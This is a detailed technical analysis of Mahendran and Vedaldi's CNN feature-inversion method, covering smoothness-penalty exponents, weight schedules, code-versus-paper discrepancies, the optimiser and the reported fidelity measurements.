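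If fixed sample positions cause the spikes, moving them should help. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi added jitter, which shifts the image by a random amount before each pass through the network. They say this counterbalances the heavy downsampling in the early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation. For inversion they used shifts of up to about a quarter of the layer's stride. At relu3, where the stride is 16, the shift is at most 3 pixels in each direction, so the samples move across only a small part of the gaps between them. They do not report whether total variation proper still produces spikes with jitter, so it is unclear whether jitter would have let them keep β = 1 and its sharper edges.

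### Evidence from interpolation

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe spikes as a known problem in interpolation and point to a restored photograph in the paper by Chen and colleagues, who kept a random 10% of a photograph's pixels and filled in the rest by several methods. Chen and colleagues don't discuss spikes in their text. They use the version of total variation smoothed with ε because exact total variation gives piecewise constant solutions.

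Their main experiment is more informative about the exponent. They compressed images by storing about 5% of the pixels and reconstructing the rest. For each of three penalties, a program searched for the most useful pixels to store, and they compared the reconstructions on three test images. The squared gradient, which corresponds to β = 2, did at least as well as smoothed total variation and took about 10 minutes to compute rather than 83. So when most of the image is missing, the edge-preserving penalty loses the advantage it has in denoising.

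This supports Mahendran and Vedaldi's choice, with some reservations. Chen and colleagues let the program choose which pixels to store for each penalty, so it could compensate for the squared gradient's blur by storing pixels near edges. That isn't possible with a network, whose sampling positions are fixed. They also stored exact pixel values, which a deep layer does not provide.

A third penalty, which Mahendran and Vedaldi did not try, gave by far the best reconstructions. It squares the second derivative of the image instead of the first, so it penalises changes in slope but not steady ramps. It might have reduced the pointed peaks that β = 2 leaves around samples, since these peaks bend sharply at the top, but it also blurs edges.

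### The case for an exponent below one

Raising the exponent to two moves the penalty further away from the statistics of real photographs. Krishnan and Fergus, in *Fast Image Deconvolution using Hyper-Laplacian Priors* (2009), describe the distribution of gradients in natural scenes by the formula

p(d) ∝ exp(−k|d|^β)

where d is the difference between neighbouring pixels. They report that exponents between 0.5 and 0.8 typically fit well. Taking the negative logarithm of this probability gives k|d|^β, which is a smoothness penalty with exponent β (applied to horizontal and vertical differences separately). An exponent of two corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, one to a Laplacian, and anything below one to a hyper-Laplacian.

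Photographs mostly consist of smooth areas with very small gradients, interrupted by a few edges with very large ones. A Gaussian distribution cannot produce both. Under a Gaussian, a gradient of ten standard deviations would practically never occur, but a photograph of a dark roof against a bright sky may have many of them. A hyper-Laplacian with exponent ⅔ makes such a gradient almost 50 times as probable as a Laplacian with the same standard deviation does.

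The better fit also helps in practice, at least for removing blur. Krishnan and Fergus blurred seven greyscale photographs with recorded camera shake, added 1% noise and restored them with different penalties. They tuned the penalty's weight separately for each method and measured the gain in signal-to-noise ratio. A larger gain means the result is closer to the original.

| Penalty on the gradient | Average gain (decibels) |
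|---|---|
| Squared gradient (exponent 2) | 6.14 |
| Total variation (exponent 1) | 8.05 |
| Absolute horizontal and vertical differences (exponent 1) | 8.58 |
| Exponent ⅔, their own algorithm | 8.93 |
| Exponent ⅔, older algorithm | 7.98 |

Replacing the squared gradient with total variation reduces the squared error by about a third. Lowering the exponent below one matters less, and the benefit depends on the algorithm. With an exponent below one, the penalty is no longer convex, so a search can end in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. The older algorithm did slightly worse with an exponent of ⅔ than total variation did with an exponent of 1.

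One step of their algorithm replaces the gradient at each pixel with a value that balances the penalty against closeness to the original. Exponent two shrinks every gradient by the same factor. Exponent one subtracts a fixed amount from each gradient's size and sets any gradient smaller than that amount to zero. Exponent ⅔ either sets a gradient to zero or leaves it with at least half its original size, which produces a picture with few changes, nearly all of them abrupt.

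That is useful for deblurring because a blurred photograph still contains information about every part of the scene. The data show roughly where an edge lies, and the penalty only has to sharpen the edge. In inversion from a subsampled layer, the same penalty also determines where the changes go, and it concentrates them around single pixels. In the grid example, the penalty is 38% higher for the softened spike than for the original when β = 1, and more than twice as high when β = 0.5. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise say that exponents below one only make the spikes worse.

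The gradient statistics don't describe how the gradients are arranged. In a photograph, large gradients line up along the outlines of objects. The hyper-Laplacian formula treats each gradient separately, so it assigns the same probability to a hundred large gradients in a row as to the same hundred scattered over the image. A picture full of spikes can therefore have natural gradient statistics and still look nothing like a photograph. For this reason, the poorer statistical fit of β = 2 is a weaker objection than it first appears, although β = 2 does lose sharp edges.

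### A quadratic penalty under another name

Mahendran and Vedaldi fixed β at 2 for their 2015 experiments and kept it as the default in 2016. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, they correct their terminology, noting that what they had called the TV norm is "actually the quadratic norm" when β = 2. Their main results therefore do not use total variation proper.

Both papers describe the penalty as encouraging images made of piecewise constant patches, which is true for β = 1. With β = 2, a gradual change in brightness incurs a smaller penalty than a sharp jump between flat patches. If an inversion made with β = 2 lacks crisp outlines, the penalty may have removed outlines that the layer preserves. In the 2015 comparison at norm1, the picture without spikes looks washed out for this reason.

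### What the quadratic penalty does to each frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of waves with different wavelengths and directions. For β = 2, the image's penalty is the sum of the penalties of these waves, apart from small effects at the borders. Mahendran and Vedaldi accordingly describe the penalty with β = 2 as equivalent to penalising high-frequency components. With any other β, the penalty for one wave depends on which others are present.

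A wave with a horizontal wavelength of p pixels and a vertical wavelength of q pixels has a cost per pixel of

E · [ 4 sin²(π/p) + 4 sin²(π/q) ]

where E is the wave's energy, meaning the average of its squared pixel values. If the wave doesn't vary in one direction, the corresponding term is zero. The next table compares patterns of equal energy, which would all receive the same squared-norm penalty.

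| Pattern | Cost per unit of energy | Relative to the 32-pixel wave |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 8 | 208 |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 4 | 104 |
| Wave 4 pixels long | 2 | 52 |
| Wave 8 pixels long | 0.59 | 15 |
| Wave 16 pixels long | 0.15 | 4 |
| Wave 32 pixels long | 0.04 | 1 |
| Uniform colour | 0 | 0 |

If the checkerboard and the 32-pixel wave instead have the same peak brightness, the ratio is 416, because the smooth wave is below its peak at most pixels and so has only half the checkerboard's energy. Total variation with an exponent of one also penalises the long wave less, but at equal energy the checkerboard's penalty is only 16 times as large.

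The quadratic penalty slightly blurs the image during the search. Its derivative at a pixel is eight times the pixel's value minus the average of its four neighbours, with the subtraction done first. A step against this derivative moves the pixel towards that average, which has a similar effect to the explicit blurring that Yosinski and colleagues used.

This blur removes most of the starting noise that the alpha-norm leaves behind. If plain gradient descent uses a step size at which the penalty removes 10% of any checkerboard pattern per step, it removes only about 0.05% of a 32-pixel wave. After 300 steps, if neither pattern affects the layer, almost none of the checkerboard remains, but 87% of the wave does. Mahendran and Vedaldi's algorithm adapts its step size for every pixel, so these percentages will not hold exactly. Still, some broad, faint blotches in an inversion may come from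 the random start and not from the network.

The separation by frequency also explains why the quadratic penalty removes high-frequency adversarial patterns so effectively. It treats real detail of the same size in the same way. The barbs of a feather or the hairs of a fox's coat may repeat every 4 pixels, and the penalty is then 52 times as large for them as for an equally strong 32-pixel wave. Krishnan and Fergus note the same trade-off in deblurring, where a Gaussian model of the gradients allows a very fast solution by Fourier transform but often gives mediocre pictures.

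## How are the weights of the terms chosen?

The weights have to balance terms of very different sizes. The fidelity loss normally lies between 0 and 1. If every colour value in a photograph of AlexNet's input size differs from the average by 50, the sum of the sixth powers of these differences is about 2.4 quadrillion. The quadratic smoothness penalty of an ordinary photograph is several million. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi derived a starting value for each weight from the expected size of its penalty, but the smoothness weights they used are far from it. In 2016 they built the expected sizes into the penalties and left one weight to adjust.

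### The 2015 recipe

Mahendran and Vedaldi first divide the squared distance between activations by ‖Φ0‖², so that the loss near the optimum has the same range at every layer. Then they rescale the image. Let σ be the average Euclidean norm of a training photograph, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared colour values. The search works on an image x with a norm of about 1, and the network receives σx, which has ordinary contrast:

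‖Φ(σx) − Φ0‖² / ‖Φ0‖² + λα·Rα(x) + λV·RV(x)

To find λα, suppose that most pixels of σx have a magnitude near B, the edge of the natural range. The pixels of x then have a magnitude of B/σ, and the alpha-norm penalty is about HW·B^α/σ^α. The weight is the reciprocal of this:

λα ≈ σ^α / (HW·B^α)

With this weight, the penalty contributes about 1 for an image at the edge of the range. The smoothness weight follows in the same way, with a typical gradient length aB in place of B:

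λV ≈ σ^β / (HW·(aB)^β)

Here a is a small fraction that relates the size of the image's gradients to the range of its pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest B = 128 and, as an example, a = 1%. They had already given both formulas in the first public version of the paper, in December 2014.

λα is 2.16×10⁸ in all the experiments. For AlexNet, λV is 0.5 for layers 1 to 6 (conv1 to relu2), 5 for layers 7 to 12 (pool2 to relu4) and 50 for layers 13 to 20 (conv5 to fc8).

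### Checking the formulas against the published weights

The paper gives no value for σ, but the published λα implies one. The following figures are arithmetic from the formulas, not published results. With α = 6, B = 128 and an image of 227 by 227 pixels,

σ⁶ ≈ 2.16×10⁸ × 51,529 × 128⁶ ≈ 4.9×10²⁵

so σ is about 19,100. Putting this into the second formula with β = 2 and a = 1% gives a smoothness weight of about 4,300. The largest weight in the paper is 50. Solving for a instead shows what gradient each published weight would correspond to.

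| λV | Implied a | Implied gradient length aB |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 (from the suggested a) | 1% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 9% | 12 |
| 5 | 29% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 119 |

The suggested a is too small for photographs. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi put the typical gradient length at about 12, and with that value the 2015 formula gives a weight of 47, almost exactly what they used for the deepest layers. A gradient of 38 is more like a clear edge than a typical gradient, and one of 119 is nearly the full distance from average to white. The formula therefore gives a reasonable starting point if a is realistic, but it doesn't depend on the layer, and the weights of 5 and 0.5 must come from tuning. Their spacing in factors of ten also suggests a coarse search.

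The balance at the start of a search can be calculated without knowing σ. In random noise, neighbouring values are independent, so the squared difference between two neighbours is on average twice the mean square of a single value. The penalty adds two of these squared differences for each position, one to the right and one below, so the quadratic penalty of unit-norm noise is about 4. Multiplied by the three values of λV, this smoothness term contributes 2, 20 or 200 to the objective, while the alpha-norm term contributes about 0.14. For an ordinary photograph, the smoothness term is roughly λV/42, or 0.01, 0.12 and 1.2 for the three weights. At deep layers, the first steps of an inversion therefore mostly smooth the noise, and the fidelity loss matters more once the image is fairly smooth.

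### What the released code does

Mahendran and Vedaldi's code for the 2015 experiments has a default smoothness weight of 10 and a default alpha-norm weight of 8×10⁻¹⁰, which look quite different from the paper's values. Most of the difference comes from scaling. The code stores the image at ordinary contrast, so its pixels are σ times larger than those of x, and it divides both penalties by 2σ². For the quadratic smoothness penalty, σ cancels, so the paper's λV is half the code's weight. Settings of 1, 10 and 100 in the code correspond to 0.5, 5 and 50 in the paper.

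For the sixth power, σ does not cancel:

λα = ½ × 8×10⁻¹⁰ × σ⁴

This equals 2.16×10⁸ only if σ is about 27,100, not 19,100. With the larger σ, the formula for λα would give 1.75×10⁹, eight times the published weight. Part of the discrepancy may come from the formula counting pixels while the penalty sums three colour values per pixel, but this accounts for only a factor of three. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because the penalty raises pixel values to the sixth power, so an eightfold change in weight changes the effective limit on those values by a factor of only 1.4.

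Other differences affect the experiments themselves. The next table lists runs where the code's smoothness weight, converted to the paper's scale, differs from the paper's. HOG and DSIFT are older, hand-designed representations that record the directions of edges in small cells of the image.

| Run | λV in the code | λV in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| HOG and DSIFT error measurements | 0.5 | 5 |
| Spike comparison at norm1, with β = 2 | 50 | 0.5 (layer schedule) |
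| Several inversions from pool5 | 0.5, in effect 3 | 50 (layer schedule) |
| Several inversions from relu6 | 5, in effect 30 | 50 (layer schedule) |
| Several inversions from relu7 and fc8 | 50, in effect 300 | 50 (layer schedule) |

The "in effect" values arise because the code computes six inversions at once. It divides the fidelity loss by the combined size of six copies of the target, but adds up the penalties of the six images without dividing. The penalties therefore count six times as much for each image as they would in a single run. If this version of the code produced the alternative reconstructions from fc8 on the paper's first page, their effective smoothness weight was 300. The code may have changed after the experiments, so none of these mismatches proves that a printed result used the wrong weight.

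In the spike comparison at norm1, the code applies 100 times the smoothness weight recommended for that layer, so the washed-out look of the picture with β = 2 may be due as much to the weight as to the exponent. The code also uses the same multiplier for both exponents, which leaves the penalties unequal in strength. A gradient of length 12 adds 12 to the penalty with β = 1 and 144 with β = 2. The 2016 version largely avoids this problem by dividing by V^β, so that a typical gradient adds the same amount under either exponent.

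### One weight instead of two

Mahendran and Vedaldi reorganised the objective in 2016 so that each term is near 1 for a reasonable image:

Rα(x) + RTV(x) + C·ℓ(Φ(x), Φ0)

The image keeps its ordinary contrast, so σ is unnecessary. The divisions by HW·B^α and HW·V^β described earlier replace the two penalty weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi write that this normalisation "makes a very significant difference", because without it they had to tune the parameters carefully for each type of representation. Their defaults are as follows.

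| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | Fidelity weight |
| α | 6 | Exponent of the alpha-norm |
| β | 2 | Exponent of the smoothness penalty |
| B | 80 | Typical length of a pixel's colour vector |
| B₊ | 2B = 160 | Hard limit on that length |
| V | B/6.5 ≈ 12.3 | Typical gradient length |

C works in the opposite direction to λα and λV, because it multiplies the fidelity loss. Dividing the whole objective by C doesn't change its minimum and makes the two versions comparable:

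λV ≈ σ² / (C·HW·V²)

This comes to about 47/C if σ is 19,100, and 94/C if it is 27,100.

Changing C also changes the alpha-norm's influence, which the 2015 experiments held fixed, but the sixth power keeps this side effect small. In the linear case described earlier, contrast depends on the fifth root of the weight, so lowering C from 300 to 1 would reduce contrast by a factor of about three, while the pressure towards smoothness would rise by a factor of 300. C can therefore control smoothness over a wide range without making the image vanish or saturate.

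Activation maximisation always uses C = 1, and the constant Z in its loss must bring units with very different activations to a common scale. Mahendran and Vedaldi found no single value of Z that worked for all networks. They set Z = Mρ², where M is the unit's highest activation on the ImageNet validation photographs and ρ is the width of the image patch that affects the unit. With this formula, an fc8 unit (ρ = 355) that reached M would lower the objective by only 1/355², or 0.000008, while the penalties of an ordinary image add up to about 2. The best image would then be almost blank. The published pictures are not, so their program presumably scaled this term differently from the printed formula.

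### Optimiser and step size

The choice of penalty weight depends on the optimiser, because a weight is only usable if the search remains stable with it. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi used gradient descent with momentum. Each update adds the current step to 0.9 times the previous update, so steps in a consistent direction build up speed. The code runs most network inversions for 400 steps, with a learning rate of 0.004 for the first 100, a tenth of that for the next 200 and a hundredth for the last 100. It resets the momentum whenever the learning rate changes, because the old momentum would make the search overshoot.

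At the first of these rates, λV = 50 is close to the largest weight that works. With momentum of 0.9, gradient descent on a quadratic function is stable only if the rate multiplied by the curvature is below 3.8. For a checkerboard, the pattern that the smoothness penalty penalises most, this product is 0.004 × 50 × 16 = 3.2. With the weight of 4,300 that follows from a = 1%, it would be about 275, and the checkerboard would grow at every step. Raising λV in this code therefore requires lowering the rate as well.

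The 2016 optimiser adapts the rate for each pixel value separately. It is a variant of AdaGrad, a method that takes smaller steps where past derivatives have been large. With g for the current derivative and G for the running record of its squares, each step computes

G ← 0.9·G + g²

η = 1 / (1/η₀ + √G)

μ ← 0.9·μ − η·g

and then adds μ to the image and projects the result back into the permitted range. Original AdaGrad sums the squares over the entire search. The factor of 0.9 makes this version forget old derivatives, so the rate can rise again.

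If a large derivative stays constant, G settles at ten times the derivative's square, and the value moves by about 3.2 brightness units per step however large the derivative is. It can then go from −160 to 160 in roughly 100 steps. This partly explains why 300 steps, a number Mahendran and Vedaldi call conservative, are enough for very different layers and values of C. When they use jitter for inversion, they add 50 steps without it at a tenth of the learning rate, which slightly reduces the feature error. In preliminary tests, they found no significant benefit for inversion from L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature of the objective from earlier steps.

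The initial rate η₀ follows from the alpha-norm alone. For a pixel of strength B, they take the derivative of the penalty to be α/B, so a step of B²/α would bring the pixel to zero. They use a hundredth of this:

η₀ = 0.01·B²/α ≈ 10.7

The calculation omits the division by HW that appears in the formula for the penalty. A program that follows both formulas literally has derivatives about 50,000 times smaller than the rate is suited to, so 300 steps would barely change the image. Multiplying the whole objective by HW corrects this without affecting the balance of its terms.

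### The schedules for each layer

Both versions of the method penalise deep layers more heavily than shallow ones. The last column of the next table gives the approximate λV for each C, as a range covering the two possible values of σ.

| AlexNet layers | λV in 2015 | C in 2016 | λV corresponding to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 to relu2 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.2–0.3 |
| pool2 to relu3 | 5 | 300 | 0.2–0.3 |
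| conv4 and relu4 | 5 | 100 | 0.5–0.9 |
| conv5 and relu5 | 50 | 20 | 2.3–4.7 |
| pool5 to fc8 | 50 | 1 | 47–94 |

The two schedules nearly agree for the shallowest and deepest layers. For the layers in between, Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty much weaker in 2016, by a factor of at least 16 at conv3 and at least ten at conv5. The weaker penalty may partly explain sharper pictures from these layers in the later paper, although the new optimiser and jitter also changed the results.

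VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet but with more filters, uses the same schedule. For the deeper VGG-VD-16, C is 300 up to conv4_3 (the last convolution of the fourth stage), 100 at conv5_1, 20 up to conv5_3 and 1 after that. For HOG and DSIFT, C is 100. The redesigned method still needs tuning, but only of C, which takes one of four values.

### Judgement by eye

In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred to choose the weights by judging the pictures, because they wanted "visually meaningful images". They also considered cross-validation, an automatic method that would try several weights on a set of images and keep the one with the lowest feature error. They looked at the errors too, and describe their choice as both quantitative and qualitative.

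The weights could hardly have been chosen by feature error alone. If the search always found the true minimum, adding a penalty could never bring the activations closer to the target, so the weight with the lowest feature error would be zero. A real search can get closer with some smoothing than without, since the penalty may steer it away from poor local minima. But the weight that most helps the optimiser is not necessarily the one that gives the most readable picture.

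Choosing the weights by eye makes sense for a visualisation tool, but it complicates comparisons between layers. In the 2015 schedule, λV rises tenfold between relu2 and pool2, and again between relu4 and conv5. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that the convolutional layers preserve the photograph "with increasing fuzziness", and describe this as a progression through the network. Some of the fuzziness must come from the smoothness penalty, which is 100 times heavier at conv5 than at conv1. Comparing what the layers retain requires the same weight at every layer, and Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same weight for their error measurements but not for their main series of pictures.

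Comparisons with later methods are similarly difficult. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not choose their recommended weights to minimise feature error, so a method with a lower error may simply be less regularised. A method that produces more attractive pictures is convincingly better only if someone has tuned the old penalties with similar care for the same network and layer. The published schedules are a weak substitute for this tuning, because Mahendran and Vedaldi justified the 2016 values with error measurements and human ratings for AlexNet only. For the VGG networks, they give the chosen values of C without comparable measurements.

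## How much fidelity does smoothness cost?

The loss of fidelity depends mainly on the layer. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi increased the smoothness penalty a hundredfold and measured how far the activations of AlexNet inversions moved from their targets. At conv1 the average feature error rose from 10% to 41%, while at fc8 it rose from 5.3% to 8.5%. At six layers in between, a moderate increase brought the activations slightly closer to the target, which suggests that the search had not found the best image with the lighter penalty.

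### The 2015 measurements

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all 20 layers of AlexNet for the first 100 photographs of the ImageNet 2012 validation set, which the network had not seen in training. They kept the alpha-norm weight λα fixed and set the smoothness weight λV to 0.5, 5 and 50. For each inversion x* they computed

feature error = ‖Φ(x*) − Φ0‖ / N

where N is the average distance between the activations of two different photographs from the set of 100. An error of 0% is a perfect match. At 100%, the inversion is as far from its target as a typical unrelated photograph. Without this division the distances would mean little. A distance of 0.1 is large if all photographs produce nearly the same activations, and a distance of 100,000 is small if they produce very different ones.

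The table gives the average error in per cent for 12 of the layers, with the standard deviation across the 100 photographs.

| Layer | λV = 0.5 | λV = 5 | λV = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0 ± 5.0 | 20.2 ± 9.3 | 40.8 ± 17.0 |
| pool1 | 21.9 ± 9.2 | 30.3 ± 13.6 | 54.1 ± 22.7 |
| relu2 | 12.9 ± 5.3 | 17.4 ± 5.0 | 32.8 ± 7.7 |
| relu3 | 16.5 ± 5.3 | 15.1 ± 3.3 | 26.9 ± 5.2 |
| conv4 | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 13.3 ± 2.6 | 23.3 ± 4.1 |
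| conv5 | 12.6 ± 2.8 | 15.4 ± 2.7 | 25.7 ± 4.3 |
| relu5 | 15.6 ± 5.1 | 13.9 ± 3.2 | 20.1 ± 4.3 |
| pool5 | 16.6 ± 4.6 | 15.5 ± 3.5 | 19.0 ± 4.3 |
| fc6 | 12.4 ± 3.5 | 14.2 ± 3.7 | 18.6 ± 4.9 |
| relu6 | 15.8 ± 4.5 | 13.7 ± 3.1 | 18.7 ± 3.8 |
| fc7 | 12.8 ± 6.4 | 15.4 ± 10.3 | 17.1 ± 3.4 |
| fc8 | 5.3 ± 1.1 | 5.9 ± 0.9 | 8.5 ± 1.3 |

Going from the lightest to the heaviest penalty adds about 31 percentage points to the error at conv1 and 32 at pool1, but only about 3 at relu6 and fc8. Relative to its starting value, however, the error grows by 60% at fc8 and 18% at relu6. Comparisons between layers are rough because each layer has its own N. If photographs of different objects have very different class scores, N is large at fc8, and a given distance is a smaller percentage.

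With the weight that Mahendran and Vedaldi recommend for each layer, the average error exceeds 20% at only four of the 20 layers: pool1, norm1, conv5 and relu5. Their choice sacrifices the most fidelity at conv5, where the error with λV = 50 is twice the error with the lightest setting.

The table has no results for λV = 0, so it shows how much additional smoothing reduces fidelity, but not how much the lightest setting reduces it compared with no smoothing.

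### Why the first layers lose most

A simplified case shows how the loss arises. Suppose a photograph contains a wave of amplitude a₀, and the layer's activations depend on the wave's amplitude with strength k. The quadratic smoothness penalty charges p per unit of the wave's energy. The search then minimises

k(a − a₀)² + λV·p·a²

and the fraction of the wave that it gives up is

λV·p / (k + λV·p)

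The value of p is 52 times as large for a wave 4 pixels long as for one 32 pixels long. The next table applies the formula to both waves, assuming that the layer responds to them equally and that the medium weight removes 1% of the longer wave.

| Smoothness weight | 32-pixel wave lost | 4-pixel wave lost |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of medium | 0.1% | 5% |
| Medium | 1% | 34% |
| Ten times medium | 9% | 84% |

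Each conv1 unit covers a patch only 11 pixels wide, so fine patterns make up much of what it responds to. A penalty that removes those patterns must change the activations. The formula may also explain why the measured error at conv1 only doubles with each tenfold increase in the weight. Once most of a fine wave is gone, a heavier penalty can't remove much more of it, and the additional loss comes from coarser waves.

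At a deep layer, k may be close to zero for a particular fine pattern, so removing that pattern has almost no effect on how well the activations match. The layer may also respond to a feather in the same way if its barbs are shifted slightly sideways or somewhat blurred. In either case, some image smoother than the photograph probably has nearly the same activations.

With λV = 50, the smoothness penalty of an ordinary photograph (about 1.2) exceeds the fidelity loss of a blank image that leaves the layer's activations close to zero (about 1). At conv1, a blank image could therefore have a lower objective than the original photograph, even though the photograph matches the target perfectly. The result is a compromise between the two. At fc8 the same penalty applies, but many other images have nearly the right class scores, so the optimisation can reach a smooth one.

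### When heavier smoothing lowers the error

If the search always found the best image, more smoothing could not improve the match. Let x_a be the best image for a smoothness weight a, and x_b the best for a larger weight b. Each must be at least as good as the other under its own weight:

ℓ(x_a) + a·R(x_a) ≤ ℓ(x_b) + a·R(x_b)

ℓ(x_b) + b·R(x_b) ≤ ℓ(x_a) + b·R(x_a)

Adding the two lines shows that R(x_b) is no larger than R(x_a), so the heavier weight gives an image that is at least as smooth. The first line then shows that ℓ(x_a) is no larger than ℓ(x_b), so the lighter weight gives at least as good a match. (In the 2015 objective, ℓ here has to include the fixed alpha-norm term. The fidelity loss alone could fall a little if the alpha-norm term rose.)

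The measured errors do not follow this rule at conv3, relu3, conv4, relu5, pool5 and relu6, where λV = 5 gave a lower average than λV = 0.5. The differences range from 0.1 points at conv3 to 2.1 at relu6. Mahendran and Vedaldi report no significance test, and their standard deviations describe the spread across photographs. With 100 photographs, the standard error of each average is a tenth of its standard deviation. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the difference is roughly four times its standard error at relu6 (slightly less), three times at conv4 and relu5, and twice at relu3 and pool5, while at conv3 it is negligible. A paired comparison would be more informative because both settings used the same photographs. Still, chance is unlikely to explain all six results.

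The search process may be a better explanation. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the objective is generally not convex, so gradient descent can end in a local minimum. A moderate smoothness penalty may help it avoid poor minima by steering it early on towards photograph-like images, where the derivative of the fidelity loss is a more reliable guide.

ReLUs could contribute to the problem. If a unit should be active but its input is below zero, its ReLU passes back a derivative of zero, so the unit's own mismatch can't guide the search towards turning it on. Inverting the layer just before the ReLU avoids this, because negative values there still have a derivative. The results at two stages fit this explanation. The medium weight beats the lightest at relu5 and relu6, but the lightest is better at conv5 and fc6, which supply the inputs to those ReLUs. Other layers fit less well, since the medium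 weight also helps at conv4 but not at relu4 or relu7.

A simple test would be to start the lightly penalised search from the image found with the medium weight. If it then reached a lower error than the search started from noise, the search from noise must have got stuck or stopped too early. Mahendran and Vedaldi report no such test.

Part of the average error at these layers comes from favouring smooth images, and part comes from the search failing to find an equally smooth image that matches the activations more closely.

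### The 2016 measurements

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the AlexNet experiment with their revised objective, varying the fidelity weight C (a larger C means less smoothing). They also measured how much inversions from different random starts differed and which class the network assigned to each inversion.

The feature error is again an average over the first 100 validation photographs. With C large enough, it stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. A small C made inversions of early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on deep layers, in line with the 2015 results. Similar percentages in the two papers do not indicate similar accuracy, however, because the papers define the error differently. The 2016 formula divides the squared distance by the squared length of the target, so an error of 10% to 20% corresponds to a distance of 32% to 45% of that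 length.

An error averaged over thousands of units also doesn't show which units are wrong. Large activations dominate the sum, so an inversion can have a low error while missing many weak activations entirely.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of 24 photographs from 24 random noise starts to test whether differences between inversions of the same photograph reflect real ambiguity in the layer or a search that sometimes gets stuck. If some starts had ended with much larger errors than others, the search would probably have been getting stuck. The standard deviation of the feature error across starts, averaged over the photographs, was about 0.02 or less for every C except 1.

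A small spread makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since all 24 searches could get stuck at similarly poor images. It also doesn't measure how different the inversions look, because very different images can have the same error. The exception matters because C = 1 is the recommended setting from pool5 onwards. The inversions from fully connected layers, which vary most in the position and number of objects, therefore come from the setting with the least consistent errors.

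For these layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi rely on the third measure, classification consistency, which is the share of inversions that AlexNet puts in the same class as the original photograph. With a suitable C for each layer, this share was above 0.8 in most cases, and even odd-looking inversions of deep layers kept the photograph's class.

Classification consistency shows whether a feature error of 10% or 20% affects the network's prediction, which the error alone does not. It is a demanding test for an early layer, because the mismatch passes through all the remaining layers and could grow. It adds much less for fc8, where the class is the unit with the highest score. If the best score leads the next by a margin m, the class cannot change unless the distance between achieved and target scores is at least m/√2. The minimum error needed to change the class is therefore very small for a near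 tie and larger for a confident prediction.

An inversion can keep its class without looking natural. The unrecognisable but confidently classified images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated would pass this test. An inversion can also keep its class while losing colour, position or anything else that doesn't affect the choice among 1,000 classes. At a share of 0.8, one inversion in five changed its class.

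Neither paper measures how the exponents affect fidelity. All the reported errors use α = 6. For the smoothness exponent β, Mahendran and Vedaldi provide example images but no average errors, so it is unknown whether the spiky images from β = 1 match their targets better or worse than the blurred ones from β = 2.

### The comparison with HOGgle

The measurements so far compare the method only with itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared it with HOGgle, the closest existing method, on inverting HOG, a hand-designed descriptor of edge directions. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes HOGgle in detail. HOGgle learns two matched dictionaries from millions of image patches, one of image fragments and one of the corresponding HOG descriptors. To invert a descriptor, it finds a few dictionary entries that add up to it, then sums the matching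 image fragments.

Both of Mahendran and Vedaldi's papers report errors averaged over 100 validation photographs. "Bilinear HOG" is a variant of HOG that splits each edge between the two nearest directions.

| Descriptor and method | Error in 2015 (%) | Error in 2016 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HOG, HOGgle | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| HOG, penalised search | 28.1 | 36.6 |
| Bilinear HOG, penalised search | 10.7 | 11.6 |
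| DSIFT, penalised search | 10.9 | 9.4 |

The penalised search comes much closer to the target descriptor in both years, though it took 60 seconds per image and HOGgle took two or three. However, the measure favours the search, because the search computes the HOG descriptor of its current image at every step and reduces the mismatch directly. HOGgle never computes the descriptor of the image it produces, so it cannot correct a mismatch.

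The two columns are not directly comparable, because only the 2016 figures are squared and each paper normalises the distance differently. Even if the normalisers were equal, a 2015 error of 30% would become 9% in 2016. The 2016 search also used a different optimiser, different weights and a hard limit on pixel values. The papers also report different kinds of uncertainty. For HOGgle, the ±13.7 in the 2015 paper is the standard deviation across photographs, and the ±2.3 in the 2016 paper is a 95% confidence interval for the average.

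Both papers used the public HOGgle code, so its results allow a rough comparison between them. In 2015 the penalised search had 42% of HOGgle's error. In 2016 it had 61%, and if the 2016 errors are squared distances, the unsquared distance is about 78% of HOGgle's. The later version therefore seems to beat HOGgle by less on HOG, although the gap is still far larger than the confidence intervals. Mahendran and Vedaldi do not comment on the change.

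Vondrick and colleagues had searched directly for an image with the right descriptor, but this did no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi take their own success as evidence that the choice of regulariser matters, along with the ability to compute the descriptor's derivative. But the earlier search also built images from a fixed set of edge-like patterns and adjusted one coefficient at a time, and Vondrick and colleagues judged it by pixel similarity and human recognition, not by feature error. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the derivative.

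The other rows of the table suggest that the derivative has a large effect on the error. Standard HOG assigns each edge entirely to one of 18 directions, so rotating an edge slightly doesn't change the descriptor until the edge crosses into the next direction, when the descriptor jumps. The derivative therefore gives the search no information about which way to rotate an edge. Bilinear HOG changes gradually as an edge rotates, and with the same penalty weights its error in 2015 was 10.7%, compared with 28.1% for standard HOG. Much of the error on standard HOG therefore probably comes from the search failing, not from the smoothness penalty.

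DSIFT had almost the same error as bilinear HOG, but its inversions showed much more detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference to HOG's heavier normalisation, which discards more of the image. A low feature error means that the inversion has reproduced what the descriptor records, even if the descriptor records little of the image.

### Activations or pixels?

Mahendran and Vedaldi look for differences between a reconstruction and the original photograph that the more familiar method, comparing pixels, would count as errors.

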